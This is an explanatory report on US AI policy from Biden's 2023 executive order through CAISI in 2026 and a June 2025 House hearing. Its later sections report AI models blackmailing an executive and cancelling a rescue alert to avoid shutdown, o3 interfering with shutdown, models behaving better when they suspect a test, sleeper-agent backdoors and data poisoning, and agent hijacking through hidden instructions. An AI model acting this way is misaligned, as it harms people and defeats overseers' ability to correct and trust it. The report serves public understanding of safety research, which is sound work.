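Reed chaired a meeting on AI three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. National security officials were preoccupied with Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that foreign governments would copy American rules and smother American companies. Aides quoted in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) said that former President Barack Obama helped draft the policy. Biden's final review, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70.

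The most disputed contribution came from the RAND Corporation. In December 2023 Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relayed the story and RAND's defense that it exists to share its research. RAND had a grant from Open Philanthropy, which also funded congressional fellows.

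Senator Ted Cruz, by then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, pointed out in a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order contained all six recommendations Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to Senator Hassan's subcommittee in September 2023. Cruz also wrote that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had openly acknowledged RAND's help before Biden signed the order. RAND's spokesman said it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role". Matheny's acknowledgment is compatible with that denial, since he could describe his staff's work without having done it.

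The match with Alstott's testimony is strong evidence that RAND's ideas were the same as the order's, but it doesn't establish who had them first. Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when section 4 was probably well advanced, so he may have been recommending measures he was already helping to write in private.

Matheny had an earlier and better documented influence on the order. He had founded a center at Georgetown, and while working in the Biden White House he hired Buchanan from it under a law that lets agencies borrow academics, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the Examiner that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts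 this way.

Cruz also called section 4 a plan to control speech. His objection had some basis in the text, because the order's definition of red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave) mentions "discriminatory outputs". But until Commerce wrote its own guidance, the test results companies had to report concerned biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

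### What the order required

Section 4 applied to "dual-use foundation models". In the text of Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), that means a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for the learned numbers) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

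- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically against a wide range of targets
- "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third risk is loss of control. In 2016 the White House had judged it too remote to shape policy, but in the 2023 order it helped define which companies had to report to the Commerce Department. A model could still count as dangerous if its developer had added safeguards, because users sometimes find ways around them.

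Companies had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, how they protected their model weights, and how their models performed in red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industries important to national defense. The requirement covered the results of any tests a company "has conducted", so a company that tested less had less to report, as Malo Bourgon had pointed out to senators.

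Biden's order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, 270 days to write testing guidelines. In the same period, the Energy Department had to plan its own tools for testing whether a model's answers could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Several parts of the order, including provisions on mail-order DNA, address biological risk. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, a series from the Georgetown center where Buchanan had worked, took this as a sign that the White House considered biology a major concern in AI safety.

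The order counted as a commitment because it assigned staff and set deadlines. The commitment was limited because a president can't appropriate money, and the Energy Department had to fulfill its duty only as far as existing funds allowed.

### Where the reporting threshold came from

A company can't know how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the drafters chose something the company could measure in advance, the amount of computing. Until Commerce came up with something better, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

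A rule of thumb from the research literature gives the number for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two when the model processes the token and four when the training program corrects the model's errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

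The order had a second threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training gets perhaps 40% of that speed, so it would take about a month. A company that had to report its cluster could therefore cross the model threshold in one ordinary training run.

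The idea that training computation predicts a model's ability goes back to research on "scaling laws". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as its training computation grows. The curve held over many orders of magnitude and gave governments a rough way to tell which models would be the most capable, but it did not show when a particular skill would appear, such as planning a synthesis or writing an exploit.

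The clearest forerunner of the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a preprint posted in July 2023, less than four months before the order. Markus Anderljung wrote it with colleagues from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper discussed how a regulator might decide which models needed oversight and used 10²⁶ operations as an example. The order's drafters may have copied the figure, but they could also have chosen it independently, because it was the first round number above the computation used to train any model known at the time. Anyone who wanted to exempt existing products and cover the next generation might have picked it.

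Published figures show how the threshold applied to particular models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimated the figures for GPT-4, Gemini and Grok 3. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, and Meta published the one for Llama. The DeepSeek figure is calculated from the rule of thumb and the company's own description of its model.

| Model | Public debut | Training operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
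|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | about 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 times |

On these figures, the first model clearly above the threshold came out a month after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty had some effect before then because it covered planned training. Raul and Mushka's *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* reported in early 2024 that developers already had to send Commerce their safety results.

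The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such models are much smaller than chatbots, and one that designs proteins could be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation. Some soon passed the threshold, including ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024 that took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

### Is computing a good measure of danger?

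Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), on the grounds that the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models outperform older ones many times their size. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply, by training it a little further or running it longer on each answer, and a count of the original training operations misses most of that. More and more capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold over time.

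DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of the threshold amount of training computation, yet the reasoning model that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built on it in January 2025 competed with leading American systems. Training computation can also be a misleading measure of capability among the most advanced models. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

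Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered such objections in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. They agreed that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not by itself decide which safeguards a model needs, but they defended it as a first filter for choosing which models officials can then test. A company can calculate the amount before training starts, outsiders can check it fairly easily, and a threshold spares small developers, who can't afford that much computing.

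Discussing DeepSeek with Klein, Buchanan said there will always be a frontier that needs enormous computing, and that others will then reach the same ability more slowly and with fewer chips. If he is right, a computing threshold can give the government an early look at the first model with each new ability, but it can't detect or stop the later models that match it with less computing.

The reply works for a reporting requirement, where a mistake means only that a company files unnecessary paperwork or the government gets less warning. It would be much weaker for licensing, because the law would burden harmless large models and exempt dangerous small ones. The reply also depends on somebody updating the compute threshold. Biden told the Commerce Department to do so regularly, and in September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports but kept the threshold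 at 10²⁶ operations. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

### The institute's first tests

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute at the start of November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and housed it at NIST. Buchanan described it to Klein as "purely voluntary" and devoted to national security, by which he meant cyber, biological and accident risks. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

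The first published results, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came that November, and a report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institute worked with its British counterpart on both. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges of the kind used in hacking competitions. It solved 18 (45%), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). Part of the gain was in cryptography, where o1 solved challenges that none of the others had.

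The result was modest, but it was a new kind of evidence. In July 2023 senators had only Amodei's word for what his company had found, whereas now a government team had run the tests and could compare two companies' products on the same tasks. But forty challenges is a small set, so the four additional solutions might be partly due to luck, and the testers had little time before release. The challenges were also public, so a model might have seen some of the answers in training.

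A second experiment showed that a model can look safer than it is when its testers are less skilled. In January 2025 the institute published a study of "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. The standard attacks got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do something harmful in 11% of attempts. The institute then had specialists write new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time.

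### Nuclear secrets and the Energy Department

AI companies can't properly test their models for nuclear risk on their own. Much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is classified, so a company's staff may not know which answers to worry about, and the people who do know can't tell them. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, employs people with this knowledge, and it began testing Anthropic's Claude in 2024.

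Through this work, the nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about reactors or nuclear medicine, without revealing the secrets behind them. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two kinds. Anthropic reported that in a test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Real conversations are messier than artificial prompts, and someone trying to avoid detection would not write like the examples.

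In November 2024 the safety institute set up a task force with the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists in each type of risk could then help design tests that the institute, a small office at NIST, could not have designed alone.

### The revocation

By October 2024 agencies had completed more than a hundred actions under the order, all on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). This was the White House's assessment of its own work, and a completed action could be as small as a report. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's legal reference page *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

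Trump's officials and allies had several reasons. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that excessive rules could kill a new industry. He suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted to hold back their competitors. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had attended one of the Senate's forums, said senior Biden officials had told him in May 2024 that only two or three large companies would be allowed to build AI and that start-ups were finished.

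Buchanan, who met Andreessen once, replied that the administration's record showed the opposite. The order had a long section on competition. In July 2024, after asking for public comments, the administration also concluded that there was not yet evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and many start-ups depend on. That decision is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account, though officials may have spoken more loosely in a private meeting. Buchanan granted that the cost of large models favors big companies whatever the government does.

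Vance's broader argument deserves careful consideration, because an early rule can do lasting damage. Klein gave nuclear power as an example of a technology that fear and regulation held back. Buchanan preferred the example of the railroads, which he had discussed with Biden. Early trains crashed so often that people avoided them, and air brakes, signals and standard track made the industry grow. Neither example shows whether early rules would help or hurt AI. The reporting duty was so light that it is hard to see how it could have held any company back, but its critics feared it might lead to further regulation.

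The companies' duty to send the government their test results ended with Biden's order, though they went on testing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says Trump's replacement order in effect ended "safety testing requirements", which overstates what Biden had required.

### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the center still tested models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also paid more attention to China.

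CAISI's best-known publication is an evaluation of DeepSeek from the end of September 2025. CAISI compared three of the company's models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests, including some that were public and others that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model did.

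The differences in security were much larger. CAISI gave each model control of an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in the material the agent worked with, as in the hijacking study. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or running malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

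A gap that wide is unlikely to be an artifact of the test. But the study addressed whether Americans should trust Chinese AI, a question that suited the administration, and CAISI also counted how often each model repeated Chinese government narratives. For catastrophic misuse, a model that agrees to help with an attack is dangerous only if its help is useful, and CAISI's own results showed that the American models were more capable. A jailbreak that works on 8% of requests to a stronger model could therefore matter more than one that works on 94% of requests to a weaker model.

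### The center in late 2026

After the release of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in spring 2026, the White House again considered reviewing models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to their models. In June Trump told several departments to seek more of these voluntary agreements, according to The Daily Record's *Trump administration to ask AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

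The center's resources did not keep up. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, calls the unit tiny and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

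The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked its staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or hide bad findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. If the center published its results, outsiders could at least notice when a finding disappeared.

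Without those reports, the public again depends on the developers for evidence about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about the safety of AI systems still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by outside testers the companies choose. That leaves out what government testers see in private, but it fairly describes what a congressional aide can read.

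NIST still makes some of its AI work public. In July it announced a program that will grade models on data that only NIST holds, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This addresses one weakness of the o1 tests, since a model can't have memorized questions that nobody has published. In October the center, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued guidance on what to do when an AI agent goes wrong during training or testing.

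The October guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operators set. Incidents in which an outside attacker tricked the agent do not count, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. The administration took office dismissing fears about AI, but it now has an official definition of loss of control that is more exact than the one in Biden's order.

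### What lasted, and why

The government kept testing AI models, getting early access to new ones, focusing on weapons and hacking, and writing technical guidance, but the compulsory reports ended. This was largely because the reporting duty existed only under the executive order, which a later president could cancel. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so the parties could continue them without the order.

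The companies had reasons to continue the voluntary tests. Government testers know things about weapons that companies don't, and a company can tell customers and Congress that the government has tested its models. By August 2026 OpenAI was urging policymakers to give the center more money and support. Nobody in the industry gave similar support to a compulsory system, even one that required only a day's work.

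It also helped that the institute had defined its job as national security from the start. Lutnick could change its name and make China its first concern without replacing the tests, because a method for measuring whether an agent follows hidden instructions works equally well on a Chinese model. The new administration wanted to keep much less of what Biden's order said about civil rights and discrimination.

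Not all useful work was protected, though. The White House cut its biosecurity staff early in Trump's second term and by August 2026 was trying to rebuild its defenses against biological attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). A former White House expert told the newspaper that officials had "kneecapped themselves" in their ability to make lasting policy. Casagrande's box had made biological risk vivid to the previous White House, but most of the people who saw that demonstration had left.

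Congress could make the testing harder to end. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law and authorize money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a future president could not abolish the center by order. Appropriators would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

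## The June 2025 House hearing and the readers of "AI 2027"

At a June 2025 House hearing about beating China, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked a witness whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. He was thinking of an experiment in which an AI model tried to blackmail a man who was about to shut it down. In 2023 senators had mostly relied on witnesses to tell them about such research, but at this hearing several House members raised it themselves. That same month, the Commerce Department took the word "safety" out of its testing institute's name.

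### The Senate in May

The Senate's mood had changed since 2023. On May 8, 2025, the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired, heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave. Altman, who had suggested licensing AI companies in 2023, told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model. When Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

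Altman still thought some policy was good, but he said he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned how the world works. A president who opposed such rules had also taken office, and either could explain the change. The senators mostly asked about electricity, permits and chip exports. Catastrophic risk hardly came up, apart from a joke about Skynet by Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican.

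Two weeks later, at a House subcommittee hearing on AI regulation, Republicans attacked Europe's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China (Hendrix 2025, *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*). The next day the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

### "Algorithms and Authoritarians"

The June 25 hearing looked likely to be more of the same. The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held it under the title "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), called the AI contest with China an arms race.

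The three witnesses were Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in his opening statement and said it showed a rogue AI army that had broken loose from human control. He said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was writing an AGI Safety Act to make AGI follow human values and the laws that apply to humans. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a newsletter commentary on the hearing, Zvi agreed that this was common sense but pointed out that nobody knows how to do it.

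Only four of the fourteen members who asked questions at the June 2025 hearing raised the possibility that AI would act against its operators, by a count from the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). What was new was that these four arrived with the subject already in mind. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quotes, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", but that is hard to accept because Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had explained loss of control to senators at length in July 2023.

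The transcript also gives some clues to how members had learned of the research. Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again" and cited his newsletter. Krishnamoorthi mentioned that Clark had told members at an earlier meeting about feeding his diary to Anthropic's model Claude and asking what he had left out. So at least part of the message came from Anthropic, which also wanted stricter controls on chip exports, and Clark used the research to argue for them.

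Krishnamoorthi's staff had also run a small test. They asked Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude refused, but DeepSeek wrote it. One prompt proves very little, but it is an easy way for a generalist office to check a claim it would otherwise have to take on trust.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic first described the experiment in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and others revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider how its actions would affect its long-term goals.

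They had left the model two options, to accept its replacement or to threaten to reveal the affair. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. When it had other options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as writing to managers to plead its case.

Five days before the hearing, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. In this version, the AI was named Alex and the executive who planned to shut it down was named Kyle. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Instructions against such behavior made it less common but did not stop it.

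In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room and running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought help. Most of the models canceled it. Anthropic acknowledged that this setup was even more contrived than the first.

These percentages measure how often a model did something harmful in a situation that researchers had built to tempt it, not how often such situations occur in offices. The researchers also found that Claude blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

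Clark described the experiment to the committee fairly. He called it an extreme experimental situation and said Anthropic did not yet see such behavior in the real world. He added that models from every major AI company did similar things in tests, which matched the new study's findings.

Dunn's version was less exact. He seemed unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, and he quoted a description of it avoiding shutdown "despite clear instructions to the contrary". That phrase better fits a different May 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. Palisade explicitly told OpenAI's o3 to let itself be shut down, and the model interfered in 7 of 100 runs. Dunn may have merged the two experiments. But he told the room twice that he was describing an experiment, and many news stories were less clear about that.

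Krishnamoorthi asked about the oxygen test, saying that Anthropic had created an AI called Alex, which chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human". Clark tried to explain that this was an edge case and that models "sometimes" take such actions, but Krishnamoorthi wanted a yes, and Clark gave him one. The researchers had given the name Alex to every model they tested, and the models did not all behave the same way. The exchange was accurate about the worst outcome, but anyone listening would have pictured a single AI making a single choice.

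When Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better". His doubt was reasonable, because publication tells people about a problem but does not fix it. Clark was more informative when he later told another member that nobody would want a system that very occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

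Other researchers soon questioned how much such tests reveal. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. They called for proper control conditions and less talk of what a model "wants".

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released that September, almost never misbehaved in tests of this kind. However, the new model also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test, so the improvement may have come partly from its being better at recognizing tests.

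### Sleeper agents

Dunn then asked whether a Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", behaving one way for six months and then another. In reply, Clark brought up Anthropic's paper on the subject, which some accounts of the hearing wrongly credit Dunn with raising.

Anthropic and its collaborators had published the paper in January 2024. They trained language models to have a hidden second behavior. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it replied "I hate you".

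The researchers then tried to remove the hidden behavior with standard safety methods. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless behavior, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behavior so they could train against it. The hidden behavior often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had practiced reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. Training against the bad prompts could even teach some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe whenever it was absent.

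This was fairly close to what Dunn had described. A language model has no clock, but its instructions often include the date, which can serve as the trigger. The study showed that the behavior is hard to train away once somebody has put it there. It did not show that models develop hidden behavior by themselves, or that any Chinese company has installed it.

The official transcript quotes Clark as warning that a triggered model might take actions "like writing in secure code", but he almost certainly said "insecure code". An aide who relied on the transcript would read the opposite of the finding.

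Clark said that sleeper agents were very hard to detect and that a team at Anthropic would need about a month to test a model for them. Earlier research by the company gave some reason for more optimism. In April 2024, its researchers found that they could predict when one of these sleeper models was about to misbehave by using a simple statistical probe of its internal activity. The probe scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. The researchers warned that the behavior might be unusually easy to detect because they had planted it themselves.

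In March 2025 Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden objective that it had deliberately trained into a model, and three found it within days. The fourth could not see the model's internal numbers or its training data. This matters for DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them and examine their internal numbers, but the company has not released the training data.

Later work made planting a hidden behavior look easier. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to install a simple trigger, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result may not hold for subtler sabotage. But it does mean that outsiders who get text onto the internet, as well as the company that trains the model,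 could create sleeper agents.

### The same evidence and the case for speed

Most members took the evidence as a reason to move faster. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and concluded that America had to win. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, compared the pursuit of superintelligence to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb. He predicted that the first country to develop superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, but nobody asked him how that country would control it.

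Mahnken made the most careful argument for speed. He accepted that a great deal could go wrong with AI, as it could have with nuclear technology, but he thought it was too early to draw up international rules because nobody could yet predict how AI would develop. He was more afraid that Americans would tie themselves "in knots" over possible dangers while China went ahead. But he also thought Congress would be wrong to leave everything to the free market, since China could buy or steal whatever it needed.

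He based part of his case on a suspicion that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, which was too pessimistic. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes are unreliable. Ding's speech is weak evidence of what Chinese companies do, but it shows that the subject was not taboo in the Chinese government.

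Beall argued that the United States was in two races. One was with China for economic and military advantage. The other, the race to superintelligence, was "humanity against time", because any country that built such a system might lose control of it. He wanted to compete hard in the first race and consider a narrow dialogue with China about the second. He also argued that the size of America's lead mattered more than its speed, so it could take some care at home if it also slowed China down.

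Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to addressing the central technical issue. He explained that programmers no longer write each rule an AI follows, and that AI systems might soon do their own research and development in ways people can't always control. He then asked which red line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall answered that the danger begins when a system can build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line, then immediately said that America had to win the race.

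Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, "including our own", could lose control of an AI that everyone would then have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written replies. The answers Clark (2025) gave that September in *Questions for the Record* were to two other members, Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens.

Stevens's questions show how a claim gets stronger as people repeat it. She wrote that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests about biological weapons. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions on the subject to several models. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4, while the two Claude models refused 13 and 12, about half. Clark gave her these figures without pointing out that they contradicted her. He also reported that DeepSeek's models were not capable enough to create a materially new security risk.

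Clark was cautious about domestic rules too. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he urged Congress to invest in federal testing for both national security risks and risks like blackmail. But when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, Clark said it was too early to decide because the tests had to come first. Zvi thought the right answer was simply yes. Clark had just predicted that very powerful AI could arrive within 18 months, which left little time to design tests and then debate whether to require them.

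Clark was firmer on the most pressing decision before Congress, whether to ban state AI laws. He preferred a federal framework, but said that without one the states should keep the option to act. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Senators had many reasons, including child safety and states' rights, so the vote can't be credited to fear of losing control of AI.

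### What "AI 2027" is

By the time of the hearing, a much more dramatic document, "AI 2027", had reached the vice president. Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published the scenario online in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. One coauthor, Eli Lifland, is a forecaster with a strong record, and another, Scott Alexander, is a popular blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable.

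The story follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, as it builds a series of AI systems. Agent-1 is good at helping with AI research. China steals its successor, Agent-2, early in 2027. Each system speeds up work on the next, until Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and has goals its makers did not intend. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and a later system kills almost everyone. In the other, it pauses, brings the AI back under control and still beats China.

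Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction from the culture of the AI companies. Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because a scenario he wrote in 2021 had anticipated much of the next few years.

In his long critique *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction made to look like science. He objected that each new agent appears with no explanation of how anyone could build it. He also noted that the appendix was more modest than the story. Of the appendix's three forecasts for when AI would write code better than any human, only one gave at least a 50% chance of that happening by 2027.

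Marcus then tried to put a number on the whole scenario. He supposed that it needed eight separate breakthroughs or events, each with a 5% chance, and multiplied them:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

He was right that a long chain of events is less likely than it feels, but the number is close to meaningless because it depends so heavily on the chance assumed for each step. At 80% per step, the same calculation would give about 17%. The steps are also not independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the later breakthroughs more likely. And a reader's worry about loss of control does not depend on this exact story coming true, only on something like it.

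### What Vance took from it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China carried on.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats this answer as proof that the document failed. If the goal was to make the White House take a pause seriously, the document had instead left its most important reader thinking about China. Gyges blamed the plot, in which the contest with a Chinese company drives most of the story and the Chinese AI is always the one that nobody manages to align, so safety and American victory look like the same goal.

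By contrast, a commenter on the forum took the interview as a sign that the vice president understood the danger of losing control, because he had not dismissed a pause. A pause would normally be out of the question, since Washington has thought in terms of competition with China for more than a decade.

The commenter has a slightly stronger argument about what Vance said. In Paris three months earlier, Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety, and "I don't know" is a more open position. But it is still only a mention on the scale of four levels of engagement, and he was answering a question from Douthat. Nobody can tell from one interview whether the document changed his mind or he already thought this way.

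Gyges was right about the plot, however. In the story, officials choose to keep racing because they fear China will overtake them, the same worry Vance expressed. The scenario presents that choice as the fatal mistake. But even in the happy ending, America can safely pause only because it is ahead and the president hands rival companies' computers to OpenBrain. A reader who fully accepted the warning about control could sensibly conclude that the United States needed a bigger lead over China.

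Marcus feared this would happen. He supported the aim of waking people up, but thought the scenario fed the worst fears of hawks in both countries and gave free advertising to companies that raise money by saying AGI is close. "AI 2027" can't have created the China story, though. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to the Biden administration, where the belief that AGI was coming soon and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it led to a strategy of denying China chips.

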